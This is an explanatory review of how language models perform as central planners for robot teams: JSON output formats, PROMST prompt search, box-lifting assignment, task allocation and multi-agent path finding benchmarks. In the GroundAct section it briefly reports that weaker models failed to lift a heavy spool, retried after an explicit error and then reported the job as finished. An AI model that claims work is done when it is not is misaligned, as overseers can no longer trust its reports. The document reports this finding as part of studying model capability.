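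These losses shrink when a model reasons in ordinary text first and then writes the JSON. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy, either with a second call that only reformats the answer or by switching on a model's hidden reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues let the model write freely and constrained only the final answer. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding did as well as ordinary decoding or better. Lee and colleagues instead measured a small extra loss from constrained decoding, but both teams trace most of the harm to the prompt.

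It is easy to set up a central planner so that it answers without reasoning first, because a robot command looks like a function call, a structured request that a model sends to another program. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer with a function call, the model wrote no reasoning first and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The BoxNet and BoxLift prompts also ask for a plan in JSON without asking for any reasoning before it. None of the output format experiments tested joint plans, so it is unknown how much accuracy GPT-4 lost this way in 2023. A current model that reasons before it answers should lose much less.

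### PROMST and the search for better prompts

In 2024, Chen and colleagues used PROMST to test how much better a planner could do if only its instructions changed. The method starts with a handwritten prompt and runs the planner on a set of tasks. A trial ends at the first error. A program then fills in one of eight templates written by the researchers, which cover:

- an answer in the wrong format
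- a planner stuck in a loop
- a collision
- a move off the grid
- goals collected in the wrong order
- running out of time
- an invalid action
- an action on an object that doesn't exist

BoxNet1 and BoxLift use the templates for format, loops and time. BoxNet2 and Warehouse also use the collision template. No template covers a robot listed under two boxes. Most templates contain the faulty answer and a short explanation, such as "The action in the response leads to collision," but don't name the robots involved.

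GPT-4 summarises up to ten of these messages, chosen at random, and then writes new prompts that should prevent the errors. It writes 20 candidates in the first round. In each later round, it writes eight more from each of the five best prompts so far, and the search stops after three rounds without improvement. To avoid running every candidate through many steps, from the fourth round a small model trained on the earlier results predicts each candidate's score and filters out the weakest. A search tries about 100 prompts in total.

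The table gives the planners' progress scores with the handwritten prompt and with the best one PROMST found.

| Environment | GPT-3.5, handwritten | GPT-3.5, best found | GPT-4, handwritten | GPT-4, best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| BoxNet2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| BoxLift | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.0 | – |
| Warehouse | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The exact wording of the templates hardly mattered. GPT-3.5 scored 0.93 in BoxLift with paraphrased templates and 0.97 with randomly varied ones. Leaving the faulty answer out of the messages lowered the score to 0.73.

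The best prompts were usually long and stated each rule separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the list of rules in the best BoxLift prompt from 326 tokens to 145, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Correct sample answers seem to have mattered less. The best BoxLift prompt states several times that a robot can lift only one box per step, yet its sample answer assigns one robot to two boxes. In the best BoxNet1 prompt for GPT-4, the sample answer has an arm move a box to the cell it is already in.

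Prompts tuned for one model helped another much less. Across all 11 tasks in the study, the prompts tuned for GPT-3.5 raised GPT-4's average only from 0.55 to 0.57. In Warehouse, GPT-4 scored 0.19 with GPT-3.5's prompt and 0.51 with its own. In BoxNet2, GPT-4 scored slightly lower with GPT-3.5's prompt than with the handwritten one. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.31 and 0.69 with the same handwritten BoxLift prompt, but 0.90 and 0.91 with the tuned prompt, so their scores with the handwritten prompt were poor evidence of which version could plan better.

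A low score with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task. GPT-4 scored 0.16 in Warehouse mostly because of the instructions, since better ones tripled the score. Each trial ended at the first error, so a prompt that just prevented early mistakes could raise the score a lot. A checker that allowed retries might have achieved some of the same gain.

A low score is more informative if it stays low after a prompt search. In BoxNet2, GPT-4 scored between 0.35 and 0.42 with PROMST and six other search methods, which suggests that wording was not the main obstacle. In Warehouse, scores with the same seven methods ranged from 0.18 to 0.51, so even a search can miss a much better prompt.

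Automatic prompt rewriting is still used to fix formatting problems. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) applies it to small models that often break the required format, as an alternative to constrained decoding, which slowed every answer and made some models less accurate. Prompts transferred poorly between models in 2024, so a 2026 model tested as a central planner with a 2023 prompt may score well below what it could achieve with instructions written for it.

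## Assigning each agent once with enough combined capacity

A correctly formatted answer can still send one robot to two boxes at once, or send a group that is too weak for its box. Avoiding both mistakes is hard because a robot added to one group is unavailable to the others.

### The one-step problem

Take *n* agents with capacities *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and *m* boxes with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₘ. To lift all the boxes in one step, the planner has to choose a group of agents for each box so that

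- no agent belongs to more than one group, and
- for every box *j*, the capacities in its group add up to more than *w*ⱼ.

Agents can also stay idle. If no such grouping exists, the planner has to decide which boxes to leave for later steps.

Each of the *n* agents can go to any of the *m* boxes or stay idle, so there are (*m* + 1)ⁿ possible assignments. Two boxes and three robots give 3³ = 27. The largest BoxLift tasks, with ten robots and up to 19 boxes, give 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

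A program can easily check an assignment by looking for repeated robots and comparing each group's total capacity with the weight of its box. Finding an assignment is hard in general, because the task contains the partition problem, which asks whether a list of positive whole numbers splits into two groups with equal totals. To turn a partition problem into an assignment problem, treat each number as a robot's capacity, call the total of all the numbers 2*S*, and add two boxes that each weigh *S* − ½. The capacities are whole numbers, so a group can lift its box only if its capacities add up to at least *S*. Since all the capacities add up to 2*S*, the robots can lift both boxes in one step only if each group's total is exactly *S*, which means the numbers split equally.

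Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the partition problem is NP-complete. A method that solved every large case quickly would also work for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

The problem's theoretical hardness matters little for a team of ten. A program can go through the boxes one at a time and record, for each set of robots already in use, the largest number of boxes they could have lifted. For each new box, every robot is already in use, joins the group lifting that box or stays free, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases. Nineteen boxes need about 1.1 million cases, which takes an ordinary computer seconds at most. Hardness is therefore a poor explanation for a language model's failure on a task of this size.

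### A worked example

Three robots have capacities of 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5, and two boxes weigh 3.0 and 5.0. The robot with capacity 5.5 can lift the 5.0 box alone. The other two have a combined capacity of 4.0, so they can lift the 3.0 box together.

Only one of the 27 possible assignments lifts both boxes. Of the others, 16 send some box a group too weak to lift it, nine lift one box and send no agents to the other, and one leaves every agent idle. The table compares the working assignment with three easy mistakes.

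| Answer | Group for the 3.0 box | Group for the 5.0 box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 and 2.5 | 5.5 | Both boxes rise |
| Uses a robot twice | 5.5 | 5.5 | Breaks the assignment rule |
| Sends the strongest robot to the light box | 5.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 | The heavy box stays down, because 4.0 is less than 5.0 |
| Adds 1.5 and 2.5 to get 3.0 | None | 5.5 | Breaks no rule, but the light box has to wait |

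The first mistake is hard to see if the checker looks at one box at a time, because 5.5 is enough for either box. If the answer lists the robots under each box, the checker has to compare the groups to find it.

In the second mistake, the heavy box's group is 1.0 too weak, and the planner can't add a robot because none is free. It has to change the light box's group, even though the checker would accept that group as it is. An error message that reported only the shortfall would direct the planner to the wrong group. The message would be more useful if it also included the light box group's spare capacity of 2.5.

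The wrong sum in the last row makes the planner too cautious. The group's combined capacity must exceed the box's weight of 3.0, so a planner that calculates a total of 3.0 leaves the box for later. The plan is valid but takes longer. A sum that is too high would cause a failed lift. A checker should add up the capacities itself and ignore any total the model has written.

The robots' total capacity has to exceed the boxes' total weight, but that doesn't guarantee a valid assignment. If both boxes weighed 4.5, the total weight would be 9.0 and the total capacity 9.5, but the two weaker robots couldn't lift the second box. Assigning the strongest robots to the heaviest box first works in the example but fails for capacities of 5, 3 and 3 and boxes of 5.5 and 4.5. It puts 5 and 3 on the heavier box and leaves 3 for the other. The correct answer puts the two weaker robots on the heavier box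 and the strongest on the other. A planner that writes down its first group without working out the rest can easily leave a box that the remaining robots can't lift.

### When the weights are hidden

In the original BoxLift, the planner receives each box's size and has to estimate its weight. If it underestimates the weight, it can send a group that is too weak even when it adds the robots' capacities correctly and uses each robot once.

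If a group of strength *s* fails to lift a box in this way, the box weighs at least *s*, so the next group has to be stronger than every group that has failed on that box. Sending a group that is no stronger is certain to fail, even if it consists of different robots. A program can catch this mistake without knowing the weight by comparing the new group with the strongest one that has failed. A test that counts failed lifts should therefore separate reasonable first attempts from repeats that were certain to fail.

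How much strength to add after a failed lift is a matter of judgement. Suppose the 5.5 robot from the example fails to lift a box of size 5.0. Adding the 1.5 robot gives a combined strength of 7.0, and adding the 2.5 robot instead gives 8.0. The first pair is enough if the box is only slightly heavier than usual. If it is one of the few boxes that are 50% heavier than their size suggests, it weighs about 7.5 and only the second pair can lift it. The second pair is safer, but using it makes the 2.5 robot unavailable for any other box in that step.

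None of this works without a record of earlier attempts. In the 2023 tests, the planner with local reviewers finished every BoxLift trial when given a history of states and actions, and none without it. The best BoxLift prompt that PROMST found for GPT-3.5 also relies on this record. The version printed by Chen and colleagues includes instructions not to repeat failed combinations, to try untouched boxes first and to add robots when a simpler group fails. It also mistakenly calls for a group that will "meet or exceed" the estimated weight, although a box rises only if the group's capacity exceeds its weight. This small error hardly matters when weights are random, but it would cause failures if they were known, round numbers.

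The same researchers tested whether lessons from failed attempts carry over to other tasks. They used Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on a failed trial and then tries the same task again. This raised GPT-3.5's progress score in BoxLift from 0.90 to 1.0. When the researchers added notes from several tasks to the handwritten starting prompt and used it on new tasks, the score rose from 0.31 to only 0.52, or to 0.63 when a model first summarised the notes. They concluded that the notes were too specific to each case. That fits BoxLift, where a failed lift narrows down the weight of one box but reveals little about the boxes in another task.

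### Why one test gives 90% and another 6.4%

In the 2023 BoxLift test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 as a central planner lifted all the boxes in 90% of trials. *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a different design for its BoxLift test, in which GPT-4o, a newer model, solved 6.4% of the tasks when it had to answer directly.

| | 2023 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
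| Weights | Hidden, with only sizes shown | Apparently shown |
| Type of planning | Stepwise, with a report on each lift | Whole plan in one answer |
| Team size | 4 to 10 robots | Not stated |
| Step limit | 20 or 25 in the released code | Not stated |
| Examples in the prompt | A sample answer | None |
| Number of trials | 40 | 140 |
| Success rate | 90% | 6.4% |

Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval is 77% to 96% for the first result and about 3% to 12% for the second.

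Generating the whole plan at once doesn't explain much of it either. The planner with local reviewers, which works step by step, finished all 40 trials with GPT-4 in 2023 but solved only 8.2% of the new tasks with GPT-4o in the 2025 test. The problem wasn't specific to GPT-4o, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7.1% and Mistral Large 2.9% when they answered directly.

Most of the tasks were solvable, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86.4% of them when it wrote a program to find the plan. This also suggests that the box weights were visible, since a program that plans every step in advance gets no reports of failed lifts and would struggle to choose groups of agents for boxes of unknown weight.

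The most likely explanation is a tighter step limit, perhaps combined with larger tasks. In the worked example, a planner could send all three robots to one box and then to the other. This plan always succeeds with a limit of two steps but always fails with a limit of one, where only one of the 27 assignments works. The 2023 limits were loose enough for a team to lift one box at a time in every task. If the 2025 limits were close to the minimum, the planner would have needed a nearly perfect grouping at every step. The 2025 paper lists time limits among the conditions for success but gives no figure for BoxLift, so this explanation is an inference.

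A high BoxLift score on one version of the task is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on another. The two scores don't show that GPT-4o plans worse than GPT-4, or that known weights are harder to plan with than hidden ones. Running the same model on the same tasks with a loose and a tight limit would show how much of the gap comes from the limit.

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) report a third BoxLift score in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, 69% for GPT-4o given only the question. They call their scores success rates, but BoxLift and BoxNet are the only tasks for which they don't divide the baseline results into right and wrong answers, and they describe one BoxLift answer as "partially correct". The 69% may therefore be the share of boxes lifted, which wouldn't be comparable with either of the other two figures.

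### When each agent has its own limits

In BoxLift, several agents combine their capacities to do one job. In many other allocation problems, one agent takes on several jobs until it runs out of time or energy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on such problems in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*. They mainly studied agents that each know part of the situation and have to talk to one another, but they also tested a central planner that received all the information and made one decision.

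Each problem has ten tasks and three agents. The 60 problems come from research projects, a cafeteria and a camping trip. A task uses up private resources, such as an agent's time, and public resources, such as the team's budget. Each agent also has an efficiency score for each task. The planner has to maximise the total efficiency of the assigned tasks under three rules:

- Each task goes to at most one agent.
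- An agent's tasks can't use more of a private resource than that agent has.
- All the assigned tasks together can't use more of a public resource than the team has.

A planner has to count each agent's private resources separately but add up budgets across the team. For example, if one agent has two spare hours and another has one, neither can take on a three-hour task, even though the team has three spare hours in total.

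Each of the ten tasks can go to one of three agents or to nobody, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible allocations. An exact solver finds the best one, and the researchers scored each model's allocation as a percentage of the best one's value. An allocation that broke any rule scored zero. The researchers selected problems with scarce resources, which are harder than a random sample would be.

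The table shows the central planner's results without a solver or calculator. The last column is the average score of the valid allocations alone, calculated by dividing the second percentage by the first.

| Model | Valid allocations | Average score, all problems | Average score, valid allocations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.3% | 79.8% | 90.4% |
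| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86.7% | 76.9% | 88.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.7% | 58.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 57.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.7% | 40.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.7% | 1.1% | – |

The models differed mostly in how often they produced valid allocations. Five of the seven scored between 85% and 92% on the problems they answered validly, but their rates of valid answers ranged from 67% to 100%. Weaker models may have failed mainly on the harder problems, which would raise their scores on the rest. GPT-5.1 gave valid answers to all 60 of its problems, but with so few problems, its underlying rate could be as low as 94%.

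Qwen3-32B gave a valid answer to only one problem, while Qwen3-30B, which is similar in total size, gave valid answers to 40. The gap is so large that it probably comes more from how Qwen3-32B handled this prompt than from its general ability to plan.

The researchers turned off every model's built-in reasoning and asked the models to write out their reasoning in the answer instead. Models that reason at length before answering might do better, so these results may understate what models could do by late 2026.

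Separate limits for each agent seem to be a large part of the difficulty. In another part of the study, the models chose dishes for a menu from a single stock of ingredients, with no agents to assign and no per-agent limits. With all the information in numerical form, GPT-4.1-mini's menus were valid 100% of the time and GLM-4.7's 98.3%, compared with 56.7% and 66.7% for their task allocations. The comparison isn't exact, because the two kinds of problem also differ in size and in how the researchers selected them.

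One failed cafeteria problem shows that a planner can do the arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong answer. The prompt told the central planner to add up public resources but keep each agent's private resources separate. One agent had six units of time. The planner considered giving it three jobs (storing ingredients, receiving a delivery and preparing vegetables), which needed 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 units. It marked this as over the limit, but its final answer assigned all three to that agent anyway. The rule, the numbers and the sum were all correct, so a clearer prompt or a calculator might not have helped, but a program that checked the final answer would have caught the mistake.

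A team of communicating agents made the opposite mistake with a public resource. The three agents knew of 63, 74 and 204 units of ingredients, 341 in total. Some treated their own share as the limit for the whole team, so the team rejected a solver's allocation that was possible. A central planner that receives the combined total doesn't have to work out the team's limit.

Even so, a discussion sometimes did better than a single decision by a fully informed planner. GLM-4.7's allocations were valid 73.3% of the time when agents with partial information discussed them, compared with 66.7% for the central planner. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chance to notice and correct errors. When the agents had all the information and could discuss it, GLM-4.7's rate rose to 86.7%. GPT-5.1 gained little, since its central planner had made no invalid allocations. The discussion also involved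 more model calls and more text, so having the planner check its own answer might have had a similar effect.

### Noticing that a job needs two agents

In BoxLift and the allocation problems, the prompt states that capacities matter. In other tasks, the planner may have to infer this. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some released in 2026, in simulated rooms described in text. An instruction might be to move a dining table to a storage room, with no mention that the table is too heavy for any one agent. In the tests with several agents, one model controlled all of them and so acted as a central planner.

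The table gives success rates for three types of task. In the first, the instruction says the agents should cooperate. In the second, the model has to work out that one agent isn't strong enough. Tasks of the third type, such as repairing a television together, also require finding tools and planning several steps.

| Model | Told to cooperate | Has to notice the need | Cooperation with tools and several steps |
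|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 93.0% | 92.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 77.5% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5% | 13.5% | 1.0% |

Mentioning cooperation in the instruction made almost no difference for the three 2026 models at the top, but it changed the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, by 12.5 and 19 percentage points. The best models therefore no longer have much trouble recognising that an object is too heavy for one agent, though they still fail about half the time when this is only one part of a longer job. These tasks test whether a model recognises that an agent needs help, not whether it can divide a large team among many boxes, so the high scores in the middle column don't show that the same models would solve a difficult BoxLift task.

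Weaker models often did not use the information from a failed lift. In an example from the paper, an agent has to clear a workbench that holds a 50-kilogram spool of cable. Weaker models try to lift it with one agent, try again after an explicit error message, and then report the job as finished.

Normally the agents had to explore to find objects and their properties. When the prompt described everything from the start, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 did worse on tasks where they had to notice the need for a second agent. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 65.4% to 42.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 63.0% to 54.0%. On tasks that required a tool, however, Qwen2.5-72B's rate rose from 56.4% to 84.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the complete description made the few relevant facts, such as an object's weight and an agent's limit, hard to pick out among many irrelevant ones. If so, a program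 that prepares the prompt could help by putting each object's weight next to the agents' capacities and leaving out properties that don't affect the job.

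## Keeping robots from colliding

A planner that has divided the jobs correctly still has to get the robots to them without a crash.

### Path finding as a formal problem

A MAPF problem consists of a map and, for each robot *i*, a start cell *sᵢ* and a goal cell *gᵢ*. A joint plan gives robot *i* a cell *pᵢ*(*t*) at every time *t* from 0 to *T*. The plan solves the problem if

- *pᵢ*(0) = *sᵢ* and *pᵢ*(*T*) = *gᵢ* for every robot,
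- in each step, every robot stays where it is or moves to a free neighbouring cell, and
- no two robots ever have a same-cell conflict or a swap conflict.

Researchers usually judge a plan by its makespan, which is the time when the last robot reaches its goal for good, or by its sum of costs, which adds up those times for all the robots. If one robot arrives after three steps and another after four, the makespan is four and the sum of costs is seven. No plan can have a makespan below the longest of the robots' individual shortest routes, so researchers often compare makespans with that length.

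Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues point out in *MAPF-GPT* that finding the best plan is NP-hard even under restrictive assumptions. Finding some valid plan, however long, is much easier.

Most definitions also have to specify what happens to a robot that reaches its goal early. In *GRACE* (Zang, Mannucci and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for comparing path planners, the robot stays parked on its goal until the end. It therefore becomes an obstacle partway through the plan, and another robot that drives into it causes a same-cell conflict.

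### A corridor with one bay

Suppose a floor has only four free cells. Three form a corridor, (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), and the fourth is a bay at (2,2), beside the middle cell. Robot A starts at the left end of the corridor and robot B at the right end, and they must swap places. The table shows two plans step by step.

| Time | Valid plan: A | Valid plan: B | Impossible plan: A | Impossible plan: B |
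|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | (3,1) | (1,1) | (3,1) |
| 1 | (2,1) | (3,1) | (2,1) | (3,1) |
| 2 | (2,2) | (2,1) | (3,1) | (2,1) |
| 3 | (2,1) | (1,1) | (3,1) | (1,1) |
| 4 | (3,1) | (1,1) | – | – |

The shortest valid plan takes four steps. Two robots can't pass each other in a corridor one cell wide, so one has to use the bay. That robot must move to the middle, into the bay, back to the middle and on to the far end.

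In step 2 of the impossible plan, A and B swap cells. A checker that tests only for same-cell conflicts accepts this plan, and would do so even if there were no bay and the task had no solution.

The shortest possible makespan therefore depends on the collision rules. It is three if only same-cell conflicts count and four if swaps count too. It rises to six if a robot also may not enter a cell that another is leaving, because each robot has to wait for the middle cell to clear.

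This task is difficult for a planner that judges each step by the distance to the goal. Once A is in the middle, it is one move from its goal, but the correct next move takes it further away.

A small change to the example produces a conflict with a parked robot. Suppose B starts in the bay and has the middle cell as its goal, while A still has to cross from left to right. B could reach its goal in one step, but it would then block the corridor and have to move out again to let A through, for a makespan of three. In the best plan, B waits one step and enters the middle as A leaves, for a makespan of two.

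A checker for whole plans can easily miss a collision with a parked robot. If robot B's list of cells ends when B arrives, and the checker stops comparing robots A and B at the end of the shorter list, it won't detect A later moving into B's cell. Repeating the last cell of each shorter list until it is as long as the longest one fixes this.

### Which tests check for swaps

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) forbids both kinds of conflict in its problem definition. Several other tests of language models count only same-cell conflicts.

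| Test | Same-cell conflicts | Swap conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 2023 | Yes | No |
| Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Rastogi, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Khatana and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, by distance | Yes, by distance |

Requiring a minimum distance between vehicles throughout their movement rules out both conflicts, because two vehicles that pass through each other are at zero distance at some point.

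The rules in the prompt also matter. *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Offline RL and LLM Collaboration* (Atasever, Hong and colleagues, 2025) told GPT-4o to keep each robot out of any cell that another robot occupies or is about to occupy. Under that rule, the corridor task takes six steps. The prompt used by Chen, Koenig and Dilkina told GPT-4 Turbo to consider only robots that end a move in the same cell, which did not rule out swaps. Some of the successful plans may therefore be impossible for real robots, especially with 16 robots on a map of 64 cells, where head-on meetings must be common.

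The way a program handles invalid actions also affects the results. Feng and colleagues replaced each invalid action with "stay" and let the run continue, but this can create a new conflict. In step 2 of the valid corridor plan, A leaves the middle as B enters it. If a program changed A's action to "stay", B would drive into A, so the program would have to stop B too. It therefore has to repeat the check after every replacement until no more actions need replacing.

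### GPT-4 Turbo on three maps

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo on three maps from a standard multi-agent path finding (MAPF) collection: an empty 8-by-8 grid, a 32-by-32 map divided into rooms, and a 32-by-32 maze.

At each step, the model received every robot's position and goal and a list of moves that would not hit a wall. On the two larger maps, it also received a description of the obstacles. A rule-based checker reported collisions and prompted the model to correct them. A trial failed if the plan took more than three times as many steps as the best plan, or if the model could not correct a step in five attempts. Each setting had five scenarios with different starts and goals for the robots.

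| Map | Robots | Success, stepwise planning | Success, whole-plan generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 100% | 10% |
| Empty | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Empty | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Empty | 16 | 60% | 0% |
| Rooms | 2 | 100% | 10% |
| Rooms | 4 | 80% | 0% |
| Rooms | 8 | 20% | 0% |
| Maze | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Each success rate comes from only five scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. By Wilson's formula, five successes out of five are compatible with an underlying rate as low as 57%, and three out of five with anything from 23% to 88%. The drop from 100% to 60% on the empty map could therefore be chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the rooms and the maze, however. With two robots, the model solved all five scenarios on one map and none on the other. If the maps were equally hard, a split that extreme would occur less than 1% of the time.

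Five trials can't produce a rate of 10%, so the whole-plan figures must come from more runs or include a mistake. Either way, whole-plan generation almost always failed.

In stepwise planning, the model never tried to move a robot to a cell that was not next to it. It failed to correct only one step, in a trial with 16 robots on the empty map. The back-and-forth movement caused 77% of the failures, and the robots also sometimes made very long detours. The 77% probably covers other versions of the test too, because the table shows only 12 failures in stepwise trials and no whole number out of 12 gives that percentage.

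A collision checker accepts plans in which robots move back and forth needlessly, but a program could catch some of these by recording where all the robots are at each step. On a fixed map, if every robot is back where it was at some earlier step, the steps in between were wasted. This check would miss a single lost robot as long as the others kept moving. However, one robot stepping back and forth isn't always a mistake, since it may be making way for another.

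### Three explanations for the failures

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina attribute the failures to three weaknesses: the model didn't understand where the obstacles were, lost information when its context filled up, and reasoned poorly about the robots' moves. Their experiments on the room map can be used to test each explanation, though they include only five scenarios for each team size.

One test of the model's understanding of the map removed the menu of open moves, so the model had to work out from the obstacle description which cells were free. GPT-4 Turbo solved 10 of 15 scenarios with the menu and 8 without it. An older GPT-4 with a context limit of 8,000 tokens solved 8 with the menu and 5 without it. The menu also reduced the number of attempts per step. With four robots, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 1.4 attempts with the menu and 2.7 without it.

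GPT-4 Turbo's results also depended on how the prompt presented the map. The model solved 10 of the 15 scenarios when the map was drawn in text, with one character per cell, 8 when the prompt listed the coordinates of the obstacles, and 6 with an image. According to the researchers, models given an image detected a wall in the middle area but did not identify exactly which cells it covered.

These results support the first explanation, but they don't explain the failures in the maze. GPT-4 Turbo failed every time there, even though it had the menu, which lists the free neighbouring cells. A robot in a maze also needs to know where a passage leads several turns later, and a list of next moves doesn't include that.

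One remedy is to give the model every connection on the map. In their 2026 driving simulation, Khatana and colleagues described the road network to a model either by the coordinates of its points or by a list of each point's neighbours. With neighbour lists, the model consistently produced routes that existed on the network. With coordinates, it sometimes found shorter routes but was more likely to choose points that were invalid or off the map. A program can easily work out which points connect, so there is little to gain from leaving that to the model.

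The second explanation is the context limit. On the larger maps, the conversation filled the context window about every seven to ten steps, and the program then started a new one with the robots' current positions as their starts. The model lost its record of the dead ends it had already tried and sent robots back into them. In principle it did not need that record, because the best next move in MAPF depends only on where the robots are now.

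The comparison of the two models fits this account but doesn't prove it. GPT-4 Turbo, with a limit of 128,000 tokens, solved 18 of 30 room scenarios with and without the menu, and GPT-4, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, solved 13. But GPT-4 Turbo was also newer, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been more capable.

Feng and colleagues instead used restarts as a remedy. They noticed that models forgot targets and proposed invalid actions late in a run, so they restarted the conversation after five rounds or after three invalid answers in a row. Both teams may be right, because a fresh description of the scene can clear up confusion about the goals but deletes the record of where the robots have been. A program could keep that record and add it to each new prompt. For eight robots over 50 steps, the record would contain only 400 cells.

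Chen, Koenig and Dilkina expected context length to be a much harder limit for large warehouses. They estimated that 1,000 robots would need five million tokens, at 250 tokens per robot per step over 50 steps, but those figures multiply to 12.5 million. A planner that works one step at a time doesn't need all 50 steps in one prompt, and a single step would take about 250,000 tokens.

Two kinds of evidence support their third explanation, weak reasoning. The first is that plans in the solved scenarios were on average 1.5 times as long as the longest individual route. This ratio overstates the waste, because each individual route is measured as if the other robots weren't there. In the corridor example, each robot's own route takes two steps and the best joint plan takes four, so even a perfect planner would have a ratio of 2.0.

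GPT-4 Turbo missed some duplicate coordinates even though the prompt told it to list all the robots' new coordinates and look for duplicates before answering. On the room map, it needed 1.2 attempts per step with two robots and 2.4 with eight, although the figure for eight comes from the only eight-robot scenario it solved. Rewriting the instructions as bullet points, adding a complete example and asking the model to guess the other robots' intentions didn't help.

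But the checker caught these mistakes and the model nearly always repaired them, so the model's poor conflict checking mostly added time and tokens. Each completed step took 15 to 30 seconds. Most failed trials had another cause.

### Getting lost and getting in the way

A team can miss its goals because a robot doesn't find its way, or because two robots that know the way block each other. A success rate that falls as the team grows doesn't show which problem is responsible. If each robot independently had a 90% chance of finding its way, all eight robots in a team would do so in 43% of trials, even if no robot ever blocked another.

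Several details of the 2024 test suggest that the robots mainly got lost. The maze had only two robots on 1,024 cells, so they can't have blocked each other very often. In runs where robots moved back and forth, the conversations were generally shorter, because the model seldom had to resolve a conflict. Obstruction probably mattered more on the empty map, which had no walls to get lost behind. Both failures there occurred with 16 robots, which filled a quarter of the cells.

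The experiment had no control with a single robot in the same maze. The two robots failed in all five trials, which is compatible with a team success rate of up to 43%. If their chances were independent, each robot could have found its way up to two-thirds of the time.

The results of Feng and colleagues also suggest that route finding is the main obstacle for weaker models. With 16 robots on empty maps, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 50% of the time on an 8-by-8 grid, 57% on a 20-by-20 grid and 47% on a 28-by-28 grid. The robots filled 25% of the smallest map and only 2% of the largest. If collisions had been the main obstacle, the success rate should have risen a lot with the extra space, though the longer routes may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

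Even small teams succeeded much less often when the map had obstacles. When obstacles covered 10% of a 20-by-20 map, the success rate of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 100% to 75% with two robots and from 94% to 44% with four. The researchers ran each method only ten times per map, so the individual figures are rough.

*Navigating Motion Agents in Dynamic and Cluttered Environments through LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a single-robot control, though on different maps. The researchers used floor plans of real buildings and gave each model one attempt at a route, written as a series of points joined by straight lines. A straight line from start to goal worked in 37.0% of the tasks.

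| Model | Success with obstacle coordinates | Success with a text grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.3% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.3% | 65.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.7% | 78.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, did little better than a straight-line path, and Claude did worse with the text grid. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did much better. If each model solved every task that needs no detour, then with its better format GPT-4o found a way around the obstacles in only about 8% of the remaining tasks, and o3-mini in 65%.

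No single map format was best for every model, so developers have to test the formats on the model they use. The text grid raised o3-mini's score by 27 points but lowered Claude's by 12. On the room map, GPT-4 Turbo had done better with a text map than with coordinates.

Conflicts are still a problem when the routes are easy. Rastogi had a model write a separate plan for each robot on a five-by-five grid and then revise the plans that clashed. All runs with two robots ended without a conflict, as did 80% of runs with three robots and 60% with four. Routes on such a small grid are short, so the difficulty was in fitting them together. A central planner could take all the robots into account from the start, but this set-up didn't use one.

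One of Rastogi's examples shows that robots can avoid a collision by changing routes instead of waiting. One robot travels from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the other from the bottom right to the top left. If both stay close to the diagonals, they meet in the middle. Instead, the first can go along the bottom edge and then up the right side, while the second goes up the right side and then along the top. The second is already at the top right when the first reaches the bottom right, and both still take the minimum of eight steps. A planner that fixes the routes first and adjusts only the timing would not find this solution.

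### Whether the maze result still stands

*Solving Multi-Agent Path Finding as an LLM Benchmark* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025), a journal version of the 2024 study, turns the test into a benchmark and adds planning for a single agent. Models succeeded at single-agent planning and with teams on the empty map, but again failed on the harder room and maze maps.

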